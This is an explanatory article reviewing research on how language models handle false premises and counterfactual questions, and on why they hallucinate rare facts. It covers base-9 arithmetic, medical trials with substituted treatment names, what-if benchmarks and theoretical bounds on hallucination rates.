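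Wu and colleagues acknowledged that base 9 may be slightly harder in itself, since its sums tend to have more digits. People might also do worse under unfamiliar rules, at least when short of time, but the study did not test them. Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 score from 39% to 88%. Wu and colleagues emphasized the remaining gap, but the improvement also suggests that GPT-4 had much of the necessary skill and often failed to apply it.

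### How far the gap has closed

Many newer models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows examples of this working on a version of Wu and colleagues' prompt. To add 66 and 50 in base 7, a model adds 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is one seven and four left over, and arrives at 146. One solution then converts both numbers to base 10 and confirms the sum.

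The gap has disappeared for some models on easy problems. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved every number puzzle in a test that used different bases.

*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that changes simple sums in nine ways, for example by making "+" mean multiplication, reversing the digits of each number, or converting the result to another base. Some sums have the same answer either way, so a model that ignored the change would score about 20%. GPT-5 clearly followed most of the new rules but still made mistakes, answering 83.7% correctly when the prompt stated the rule and 87.7% when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples.

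A control experiment helps explain the errors. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the arithmetic signs with letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4, and let the models infer each letter's meaning from examples. Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, scored 96% with eight examples. When familiar signs had swapped meanings, it scored only 29%. It could learn new symbols easily but struggled to ignore the usual meanings of familiar ones. It also struggled to convert results to another base, scoring 44% even when it was told the base and given 512 examples.

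Small models still do much worse when a rule in the prompt contradicts what they have memorised. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model with seven billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary questions but 41.2% on questions with such a rule, and one with three billion scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of arithmetic problems, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the problems, on average. Long multiplication is hard in any base, so the unfamiliar base accounts for only part of that figure. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32. It could evidently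 find the right answers, but someone who asks only once would usually get a wrong one.

Longer reasoning does not always help when a model has to discover the rule itself. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) hid special rules in chess and other games. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while comparable reasoning models scored below 25%. Knowing how a system works also does not always enable a model to answer counterfactual questions about it. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), models could run short programs well but did poorly on such questions about the same code. Rewarding correct answers during training improved their performance, and the improvement carried over to counterfactual maths problems in ordinary language.

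The better models have therefore closed much of the 2023 gap for short calculations under a stated rule. The published results for GPT-5 are a year old, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The gap is wider for small models, long calculations and hidden rules. The questions in these tests also have one correct answer each, unlike long what-if questions about history or society. Even GPT-5.5 scored only 64.62 on those in *The Illusion of What If* (2026).

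### A toaster in a clinical trial

In base-9 addition, the model should follow the prompt even though the prompt contradicts habit. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which following the prompt is much less clearly right.

They started with 203 questions based on reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. Each question asks whether some outcome, such as a cure rate, is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. It comes with the reports of the relevant randomized trials and an answer from medical experts. The researchers then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports, leaving everything else as it was. They used four kinds of replacement:

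- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a toaster or a bowling ball
- a poison or illicit drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

This produced 809 altered questions. Nine models answered them, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models with 7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models could also answer "uncertain". The main measure was evidence adherence, the share of answers that matched the experts' answer to the original question. High adherence is good for a real drug, but for a toaster it means that the model has weighed the trials as though a toaster could be a treatment.

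When the prompt included the trial reports, replacing the treatment hardly changed the models' answers. Without the reports, the models became more uncertain about the altered treatments, so they had some relevant knowledge, but the supplied evidence outweighed it. Telling a model to act as an experienced clinician made no difference. Telling it to be sceptical helped a little, but altering the treatment still raised no model's rate of "uncertain" answers by as much as 13 percentage points on average. Larger models, reasoning models and a model trained on medical text were not clearly more sensitive to the change in treatment.

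The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the absurdity. Mo and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort the reasoning by whether it recognised the problem, and its labels matched human labels in 90% of a sample of 70. Once the prompt included the trials, the reasoning almost never openly recognised the absurdity. For poisons, up to 80% of the outputs showed no sign of recognising it. One model's reasoning included a plan to calculate how many patients in "the ladder arm" had started HIV treatment. Another's suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. The second response is in some ways worse, because the model seems to have detected a problem and then invented an explanation.

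The researchers used the word "toaster" as a case study of what happens inside one model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a classifier on the model's internal state to distinguish medical treatments from everyday objects, then applied it each time "toaster" appeared in the altered trials. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled the toaster a treatment. This did not happen when the researchers scattered the word through random sentences from medical trials, so the change depended on the word's role in the evidence and not just on nearby medical language, though the case study covers only one word in one small model.

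This result is less alarming if the models were only reporting what the evidence said. The prompt asked for an answer "given the article summaries", and saying that the toaster group did better reports the trials correctly. Medical trials often have odd names, and the surrounding details still described a real treatment, so a model could reasonably treat "toaster" as a label. In the multiple-choice version, "uncertain" meant that the evidence was weak or missing, which isn't quite the same as absurd. But the models could have objected in their reasoning, and the pattern persisted when they could answer freely. Someone checking treatments would want to be told that the treatment named in the evidence is a poison.

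Some answers given without any trials are harder to excuse. Asked to compare sarin, a nerve agent, with ordinary support for patients managing their own illness, GPT-5-mini wrote that both groups had improved and that the differences between them were small. It had received no trial results, and the false premise led it directly to hallucinate them. The summary of the toaster trials did have a source, although an absurd one.

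### Walking to the car wash

Sometimes a learned association overrides the prompt even when the prompt contains no strange rule. Suppose a car wash is 50 metres away and someone asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families on 500 everyday choices of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly in 3.6% of them, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 36.4%. The paper calls these errors hallucinations, although telling someone to walk to a car wash is more a reasoning error than an invented fact. Some of the answers marked correct are debatable, such as sending a busy theatre operator a chat message about a spare cable instead of walking over.

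A second test distinguished facts the models didn't know from facts they knew but failed to use. Each of its 2,925 questions described a scientist in a way that fit two people, then added a fact that ruled one out. In the researchers' example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The models also answered separate questions that tested whether they knew the deciding facts.

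With little time to think, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. More thinking reduced its error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. GPT-5.2 barely improved, from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini got slightly worse, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low rates may not be comparable with the others. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, errors almost disappeared.

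Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often associations occur in training text. In simplified form, their model compares the odds of the tempting answer with those of the correct one:

P(tempting) / P(correct) ≈ (F_tempting / F_correct) × (C_tempting / C_correct)

F is how common each association is in the training text, and C is how strongly the association leads to its answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the link between short distances and walking is 20 times as common as the link between car washes and bringing a car. If both links lead equally strongly to their answers, the model will be about 20 times as likely to say "walk" as "drive".

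This result rests on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two associations. But good reasoning should use the rest of the prompt, so the formula describes what happens when reasoning fails without explaining why it fails. The researchers also could not measure the frequencies in the models' training data. They checked whether the models simply preferred famous scientists, but errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They suggest that the errors come from more specific links, such as those between a person and an award.

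The model gives too little weight to the prompt in the car wash case and too much in the toaster case, but both errors might come from following a familiar routine. Recommending a walk for a short distance is routine, and so is reading a trial report and stating which group did better, whatever the treatment is called. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two sets of questions. If it is right, changing how much weight models give the prompt would fix one error and worsen the other.

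### When to accept a false premise

Whether a model should accept a false premise depends on what the user wants to do with the answer. In a thought experiment, the user already knows that the premise isn't true. If an exercise says that numbers are in base 9, the model should answer in base 9, and a reminder that people normally use base 10 adds nothing. Similarly, a novelist who asks how doctors would work in a world where toasters cure infections wants to know what would follow from that premise. But if a patient attaches a study claiming that toasters cure infections and asks whether to try the treatment, the model should first explain that the study can't be right.

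The wording often makes the purpose clear. A user who writes "suppose" or "in a world where" wants the model to accept the premise, while one who writes "should I take" is asking about the real world. But a person who pastes in some trial reports and asks which treatment worked better could be a student practising, a researcher testing the software or a patient, and the model may have no information to distinguish them.

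In that case a good answer can state the conditional claim and the factual claim separately. For the toaster, it might say that the supplied trials report a higher cure rate in the toaster group. It might then add that a toaster is not a medical treatment, so somebody has probably changed the name and the user should check the original papers. The answer is one sentence longer, but it still gives the researcher the result and also warns the patient.

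Where the warning goes should depend on the possible harm. If the word is "heroin" or "mustard gas", the warning should come first, and the model should not suggest a dose. If the right answer would be completely different for a thought experiment and a real decision, the model can ask which one the user means.

Made-up names need different treatment, because "blirbex" could be a drug that appeared after the training cutoff. A model has no grounds for calling it absurd, but it can say that it doesn't recognise the name and is relying entirely on the supplied trials. The most realistic danger may be the real drug in the wrong place. A search tool could easily retrieve a trial of another medicine, and nothing in the result would look as odd as a toaster. (Questions that merely take for granted that something exists, such as Freedonia's capital, raise a related problem.)

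Models can also be too cautious. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) asked models to judge 100 counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional (dependent on something unstated). GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. A reply that hedges everything is of little use to a planner. The answer should specify which part is doubtful, for example that the premise is questionable but the inference is sound.

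Prompts alone may not produce this behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that models identify the deciding condition before answering and check the final answer against separately recalled facts. They did not test these ideas, but Mo and colleagues tried something similar with two small models. In one version, the model answered from its own knowledge before seeing the altered trials. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged implausible evidence in advance. Both methods made the models more likely to notice the absurdity and slightly more uncertain, but they still tended to accept the evidence. Mo and colleagues conclude that the remedy probably has to come from training. That training would have to include thought experiments as well as bad evidence, since a model that learned only to distrust its prompt would go back to answering 89.

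## Explaining odd outcomes and answering what-if questions

Many questions about unusual events are harder to mark than a sum in base 9, which has one right answer. When people ask how something strange could have come about, or what would have followed if history had gone differently, several incompatible answers may all be sensible. To compare models on such questions, researchers first have to decide what makes one answer better than another, and the meaning of the scores depends on that decision.

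### Dancing in a dark room

*UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) collects short situations with outcomes that don't seem to fit. In one, a band starts to perform, the electricity goes off and nobody can see, but the outcome is that people danced in a well-lit room. The task is to write an explanation that makes the outcome more likely. For a context x, outcome y and explanation z, P(y | x) is very small, and a good explanation makes P(y | x, z) much larger. Philosophers call this abduction, which means reasoning from an outcome back to something that would explain it.

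Zhao and colleagues built the collection from the wrong answers in two older tests of common sense. SocialIQA describes social situations and offers three answers to a question about each. The researchers kept the wrong answer to which GPT-3 assigned the lower probability, and used GPT-4 to write more unlikely answers. ROCStories offers a right and a wrong ending for each four-sentence story, and they kept the wrong one. This gave them 20,947 pairs of a context and an outcome. Paid workers wrote 41,711 explanations and could also mark a pair as impossible to explain. The researchers dropped a pair if more than half of the workers assigned to it marked it that way.

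GPT-4 wrote explanations of its own and also added detail to the workers' versions. For the band, the three kinds looked like this:

- The worker wrote that people suddenly found the light switch.
- GPT-4 wrote that someone in the audience lit the room with a powerful flashlight while the band played acoustically.
- In the worker's version as improved by GPT-4, the band's manager took a flashlight, found the circuit breaker and restored the power.

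Zhao and colleagues thought the worker's explanation was likely but lacked detail, while GPT-4's was detailed but less likely. The third explanation kept the worker's simple idea and added the missing steps.

Workers then compared explanations for 500 pairs from each source. The table shows how often they preferred each kind of explanation to GPT-4's own, and how often they preferred GPT-4's. The rest were ties.

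| Explanation | Social situations: better / worse than GPT-4's | Stories: better / worse than GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's | 30.8% / 32.4% | 19.2% / 42.6% |
| Worker's, improved by GPT-4 | 43.2% / 20.0% | 28.4% / 23.0% |
| GPT-4's, improved by GPT-4 | 33.8% / 21.2% | 26.4% / 28.2% |

(With ties included, the published shares for the workers' story explanations add up to 110.8%, so at least one of those figures is a misprint.)

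Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that people think of a wider range of possible events, while the model is better at filling in detail. This fits with GPT-4 gaining less from revising its own work, and with the combined explanations having their biggest advantage where the outcome was least likely. They won or tied 91% of the time in the most unlikely social situations, compared with 77% in slightly more likely ones.

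But the combined explanations were also much longer, at about 78 tokens compared with 26 to 38 for GPT-4's, and raters may have liked the extra detail. GPT-4 had also received shorter instructions than the workers. When GPT-4 got the workers' instructions, raters still preferred the combined explanations by a wide margin for social situations (44% to 21%), but only narrowly for the stories (35% to 34%). The human idea clearly helped with the social situations but may have added little for the stories.

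### A good explanation may still be unlikely

An explanation can make an outcome almost certain and still be a bad guess about what happened. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, Cameron tries sushi for the first time, dislikes it, and then wants to stay and eat more. Cameron may not want to disappoint a partner who was excited about sharing the meal, or a stranger may have offered a million dollars for every further piece. The stranger's offer would make the outcome more likely, but hardly anyone receives such an offer.

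Bayes' rule takes both considerations into account:

P(z | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

The left side is the probability of the explanation once we know the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of an excited partner, who would make Cameron stay 40% of the time, giving a product of 0.02. If the offer has a one in ten million chance of happening and would work 99% of the time, its product is about 0.0000001. The partner is then roughly 200,000 times as likely to be the explanation. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked in their instructions for explanations that were plausible as well as persuasive.

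Even the best of these explanations describes only what may have happened. Nobody can check whether the band's manager reset the breaker, because the band is fictional. The philosopher Charles Peirce thought that abduction in general only suggests what may be the case, as Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) note in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models.

### Newer models, and tests with a known answer

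Salimi and colleagues ran 200 of the same items on newer models. GPT-5.4's explanations beat the workers' in 84.0% of comparisons and the combined ones in 61.5%, compared with 56.0% and 33.0% for GPT-4o. On these figures, the best model no longer needs a person to supply the idea. However, the judge was another model, Gemini 3 Flash, and there is some evidence that models judge this kind of writing differently from people.

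That evidence comes from *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which pairs photographs with outcomes. In one item, a photograph of a blue backpack on a bench is paired with an arrest. The human explanation was that somebody had hidden drugs in the bag while its owner was in the restroom. The study compared explanations from small open models with human ones that GPT-4o had improved. With GPT-4o as the judge, one of these models, Phi-4, won 63% of comparisons on odd-looking photographs after seeing five random examples. Human judges, who looked at a sample of 50, preferred Phi-4's explanation only 12% of the time. But for ordinary photographs with odd outcomes, and with no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and the human judges both preferred Phi-4 about 36% of the time.

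Videos allow a stricter test, because the tester knows what happened. *Black Swan* (2024) used 1,655 clips of accidents, pranks and other surprises. The model received the beginning and end of each clip and had to choose among three accounts of the missing middle. People were right 90.0% of the time, and GPT-4o, the best model tested, was right 65.1% of the time. GPT-4o did worse on events that the human annotators had failed to guess (57.0%) than on the rest (67.1%). Some of the difficulty was in perceiving the video, since LLaVA-Video, an open model, improved from 58.6% to 68.6% when it also received human descriptions of the visible parts.

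In *Black Swan*, models and people wrote free-text answers about videos, and human raters scored them for correctness. When the writers had seen only the beginning and had to predict what might happen next, GPT-4o averaged 3.72 out of 5 and people averaged 3.38. When they had also seen the end and had to explain how things got there, people averaged 4.11 and GPT-4o averaged 3.41. The human answers covered only 20 videos, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, GPT-4o did better when there was little evidence to contradict a well-written guess.

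Similarly, GPT-5.4 won most of the explanation contests in Salimi and colleagues' study, but in short murder mysteries with a known culprit it chose correctly only 60.8% of the time, compared with a human average of 92.1%. On a set of longer detective puzzles it scored 42.9%, close to the human average of 47%. What-if questions also seem harder than plain description. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), a test about videos of social situations, GPT-4o recognized people's intentions 85% of the time but answered only half of the counterfactual questions correctly. Most other models showed a similar gap, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. Humans scored between about 85% and 93% on all seven kinds of question.

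### 220 questions without an answer key

*The Illusion of What If* presents WhatIfBench, a collection of questions that start from a false premise and ask what would follow. Its researchers gathered 611 candidates from websites including the *xkcd* cartoonist's *What If* series, the forum AlternateHistory, and Quora. They rejected questions that had no clear premise or only required looking up a fact. They kept 220 questions, many of which they reworded. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 combine the two.

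The questions don't come with a correct outcome. If smartphones had never caught on, mobile internet might have spread more slowly, or people might have taken up another portable device. Either answer can score well if it keeps to the premise and connects each consequence to what came before.

To score an answer, GPT-5.4 first splits it into short claims and records how they are related. The result is a graph, in which claims are points and relations are arrows between them. Only four kinds of arrow count as causal: cause, condition, result and consequence. GPT-5.4 then looks at each causal arrow separately and decides, yes or no, whether the answer states that link. The Process Metric is the share of yes decisions:

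PM = (causal links the answer states) / (all causal links in the graph)

An answer with no causal links gets 0.

The Rubric Metric works more like an essay mark. Each question has its own list of requirements, such as staying within the premise, explaining the main mechanisms, respecting what is known about the subject, and admitting uncertainty. GPT-5.4 gives each requirement a whole number from 1 to 10. With n requirements and scores s₁ to sₙ:

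RM = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / (10 × n)

The final score is the average of the two metrics, which the paper reports on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Scoring a world without smartphones

Suppose somebody asks "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" and gets this invented answer:

> People would carry only basic phones, so they would go online mainly at a desk. Because no one would have a live map in their pocket, ride-hailing apps would never spread. Taxi firms would therefore keep their telephone dispatchers. Photo-sharing sites would stay small. Commuters would scroll through their feeds on the bus.

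GPT-5.4 might extract four causal links from it.

| Link | Connecting word in the answer | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic phones → internet mainly at a desk | so | Yes |
| No live map → no ride-hailing apps | because | Yes |
| No ride-hailing apps → taxi firms keep dispatchers | therefore | Yes |
| Internet mainly at a desk → small photo-sharing sites | none | No |

The Process Metric is 3/4, or 0.75. The answer's last sentence contains no causal link, so it doesn't affect the score. But the sentence is a mistake, since commuters with basic phones could hardly scroll through feeds on a bus. It describes the real world instead of the hypothetical one, an error the paper calls premise drift.

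The Rubric Metric can catch this. Say the question has four requirements, and the answer gets 4 for staying within the premise, 5 for mechanisms, 5 for long-term consequences and 2 for admitting uncertainty. The total is 16 out of 40, so RM is 0.40. The final score is (0.75 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.575, or 57.5 out of 100.

Suppose the second and third sentences were instead "Because no one would have a live map in their pocket, people would forget how to swim. Lifeguards would therefore earn more." This is nonsense, but PM would remain 0.75 under the metric's rules because the answer still states both links. The link about photo-sharing sites gets no credit, though most readers could work out that people share fewer pictures when their camera isn't connected to anything. The Process Metric measures whether an answer spells out its reasoning, and the paper warns that it does not measure real-world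 truth. The Rubric Metric takes some account of truth because its instructions penalize serious factual errors, but GPT-5.4 has to recognize those errors from its own knowledge.

### What six models scored

The table's last three columns cover only weak answers (final score below 60). A causal gap is an unsupported link or a missing step, and fragmentation means a long chain of consequences breaks into disconnected pieces. One answer can have several of these faults.

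| Model | PM | RM | Final score | Premise drift | Causal gap | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 14.5% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 30.3% | 60.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 38.8% | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 35.5% | 70.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 38.8% | 59.9% | 55.3% |
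| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 38.6% | 66.5% | 48.7% |

These percentages cover only weak answers, so they overstate how common the faults are among all answers. GPT-5.5's percentages are consistent with either 69 or 138 weak answers. Premise drift would then have affected 10 or 20 of its 220 answers, which is about 5% or 9%.

The models' ranking looks reliable. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the same company, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 score all the answers again in case the first judge had favoured a model from its own company. The ranking stayed the same, and final scores changed by 0.63 points on average. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers made about as little difference. An answer that only restated the question scored 6.04, and four small models scored between 40.80 and 44.36.

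All six models did better on science than on history and society. The paper suggests that science has more stable mechanisms to reason from, whereas history involves many people reacting to one another. But the prompt also affects the scores. GPT-5.5's Process Metric was 72.77 on science and 57.38 on history with the ordinary prompt. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step causal reasoning, it was 63.98 on science and 68.32 on history. At least for this model, the lower history score partly reflected how it presented its arguments.

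The developers of the leading models have since released newer ones, so the table is already a record of an earlier generation.

### Do fluent stories hide fragile reasoning?

The paper concludes that fluent what-if stories "often mask fragile causal processes", and some evidence supports this. The same six models scored between 89.7% and 93.0% on IfQA, an older test that also uses false premises but asks for short answers. They had much more trouble keeping a long answer connected. Premise drift is also a failure whatever one thinks of the scoring, since an answer that drifts from its premise no longer addresses the question. GPT-4 made a similar error on a smaller scale when it added base-9 numbers as though they were in base 10.

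The causal gaps are weaker evidence. The Process Metric requires the judge to default to "no" and to reject a link that only common knowledge supports. Under these rules, 34% to 46% of the links failed, depending on the model. Yet when people checked the graphs, they accepted 93% to 95% of the causal relations. The most likely reason is that the judge had a much stricter standard. People who scored answers on the Process Metric themselves largely agreed with GPT-5.4, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.92 between people. So GPT-5.4 seems to apply the rule properly, but under that rule an unstated step counts as a fault even when it is obvious.

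The failure labels don't provide independent support either, because the researchers assigned them from the same scores and from the judge's comments. The researchers also didn't measure fluency, so we can't tell whether more fluent answers had more gaps.

The prompt also didn't include the rubric's requirements. It instructed the models to answer "carefully and directly". In the paper's worked example, the question is what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. The answer predicts a small military effect and a large social one, and discusses pilot shortages, resistance from commanders and the effect on women's rights after the war. It scored 5.0 out of 10 on the rubric, partly because it didn't compare the American case with the Soviet Union's women pilots or explain what earlier change would have made the policy possible. Both are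 fair requirements for a history essay, but the question didn't mention them.

Telling GPT-5.5 to reason causally raised its Rubric Metric from 63.31 to 68.37 but barely changed its overall Process Metric. Better instructions therefore recover some, but far from all, of the points the model missed.

The researchers had people check graphs and scores, but they did not score any answers written by people. A historian limited to a few hundred words would also leave steps out, and might score 50 or 90. GPT-5.5's score of 64.62 was the highest of the six models under these rules. Without a human score for comparison, it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 reasons worse than a person, or how much anyone should rely on its answers.

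The evidence shows only that leading models often left steps unstated in long what-if answers and sometimes stopped following the premise. A test of the written text can't establish whether the reasoning behind the unstated steps was bad.

### What can be scored when nobody knows the outcome

Few questions of this kind have an agreed answer. *Com²* (2025), a test of more complicated everyday reasoning, describes this as a general problem for tests of common sense. Testers can still check whether an answer keeps to its premise, contradicts itself, or presents speculation as certain. They can also change the premise and ask again, as with the pea-sized hail. For example, if the premise changes from smartphones never arriving to smartphones arriving five years late, the model should answer that taxi dispatchers still lose their jobs, but later.

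Researchers can often check the individual causal links in a what-if answer against ordinary evidence, even though they can't rerun the last twenty years without smartphones. To check whether ride-hailing depends on smartphones, for example, they could compare cities where people got smartphones at different times. Physical predictions are even easier to check. If a model predicts that walnut-sized hail would break the bus station's windows in Marrow Wells, an engineer can fire balls of ice at a spare pane.

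So no test can establish which of two coherent stories is right. One answer may predict smaller laptops and another better text messaging, and both may fit everything we know about technology. Claims about likelihood in such worlds can't be tested either, because no future event could count for or against a 70% chance that laptops would have shrunk.

Scores for separate links can also give a misleading impression of the whole. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before. The chance that all five happen is

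0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

so the complete story is probably wrong, even though every step is probably right. The Process Metric would give it full marks if it stated all five links. A sixth step of the same quality might earn a better mark for long-term consequences, while lowering the chance of the complete story to 26%. The final outcome may be likelier than that, since other routes could lead to it, but the particular story isn't.

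The early steps of such an answer are the safest to plan from, and a planner can check them one at a time. For the later steps, it makes more sense to ask the model where the story could branch than to ask for more detail about a single ending.

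## Why rare facts are the ones models invent

A person's birthday can be looked up, unlike how a world without smartphones would have turned out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn. Models rarely make this mistake about Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears in many texts.

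Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech had already proved that a model that predicts text well should invent certain kinds of facts at a rate one can estimate by counting how many facts of those kinds appear only once in its training text.

### Facts that follow no rule

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 is systematic, because even a model that has never read it can apply the rule for comparing numbers. One of their examples of an arbitrary fact is that a person named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't read about that lunch can't work it out from other people's lunches.

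Birthdays are arbitrary too, since knowing ten thousand of them doesn't help predict the next one. Some facts are only partly arbitrary. If Wilkins ate the same sandwich in the same place every day, a model could learn the habit and predict Tuesday's lunch correctly.

### Counting what appears once

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. It mentions the birthdays of 100 well-known people eight times each and those of 200 other people once each, perhaps in an obituary. How likely is it that the next birthday someone writes about will belong to a person whose birthday the text hasn't mentioned?

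Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this kind, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

chance of something new ≈ (items seen exactly once) / (all mentions) = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

This works because a mention drawn at random from the pile can stand in for the next one to arrive. If it gives Einstein's birthday, the other 999 mentions still include that date. It is new to the rest only if it is one of the 200 that appear once, and the chance of drawing one of those is 20%.

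The estimate divides by the number of mentions, not the number of people. Two-thirds of the people in this example appear only once, but most of the text is about the famous ones.

A fact can appear only once even in training text drawn from much of the web. Kalai and Vempala give the examples of public meeting minutes and ordinary posts, which nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training. In many kinds of data, a steady share of the items appear only once however large the collection grows, so adding more text may not solve the problem.

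### From missing facts to false ones

Kalai and Vempala apply calibration, the match between predicted chances and actual frequencies, to the information in a model's text. If a calibrated model gives each statement in a group a probability of one in a million, then on average each should make up about one in a million of the statements people write. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model that gives a group of statements too little probability can improve its predictions by giving them more.

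With the invented figures, the argument runs as follows:

1. About 20% of future birthday mentions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text.
2. A calibrated model therefore has to give at least about 20% of its probability to birthdays it hasn't seen.
3. It can't tell which of 365 dates is right for each person, so 364/365 of that probability goes to false dates.

0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 0.1995

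So we should expect about 20% of the birthdays this model writes to be false, even though its training text contained no mistakes. The model could avoid these errors by repeating only the 300 birthdays in that text. But it would then assign zero probability to statements that make up 20% of real text, so it would no longer be calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala's general result holds for at least 99% of training sets:

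hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true candidates / false candidates) − 7/√n

M is the share of facts that appear only once, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms allow for lucky guesses and for chance in the sample. Both shrink when there are huge numbers of false candidates and documents. Lunches have a huge number of false candidates because almost any combination of person, food, place and day is false.

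This version of the bound proves nothing about birthdays, however. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is far larger than M. The later version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, does cover them. With 364 wrong dates per person, it becomes

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

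Here s is the share of training examples whose question no other example answers, N is the number of examples, and δ is the miscalibration. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.005 − δ, or about 19% for a calibrated model. With a million examples the bound falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand it is below zero and therefore uninformative.

The true minimum can't be much higher than M. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises every fact in its training text. In the birthday example, it would repeat one of those facts 80% of the time and otherwise pick an unseen statement at random. The program would be useless as a chatbot, but it would be almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its statements would be false.

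### What the proof assumes

Kalai and Vempala prove their bound for a simplified world:

- The world does not change, and every training document is an independent sample of the text that the model has to predict.
- Each document contains at most one statement of the kind in question, drawn from a finite set of candidates, and each candidate is clearly true or false.
- The training text contains only true statements, and every true statement has some chance of appearing.
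- Far more candidate statements are false than true.
- Given the training text, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another, or likely to come up more often.
- The model writes without a prompt.

Some of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, since real training text contains mistakes and prompts can be misleading. The fifth matters most to the proof because it rules out any pattern that would help the model choose between unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala can relax it so that some statements are up to r times as likely as the average, but the third term of the bound grows by a factor of r. If people have regular lunches, r becomes so large that the bound is useless, and the model may make fewer mistakes. They also concede that real documents, which each contain many facts, might make hallucination less common.

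The later theorem allows prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid reply. It assumes that each question has one right answer, which is equally likely to be any of the candidates and doesn't depend on the answers to other questions. It also assumes that each answer has only one wording and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic but expect more errors when it fails.

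Under this theorem, the base model makes errors even if its training text contains many people saying "I don't know". The model learns how often people answer questions about birthdays, and people who write down a birthday usually know it. It then gives dates about as often as the people in the text do, even when asked about someone whose birthday it has never seen.

Neither theorem explains every invention. Authors and publishers advertise books and articles, so a title tends to appear in several places, and the share of titles seen only once should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a wrong title. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles, in which case a better design could fix the problem. Kalai and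 colleagues say that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

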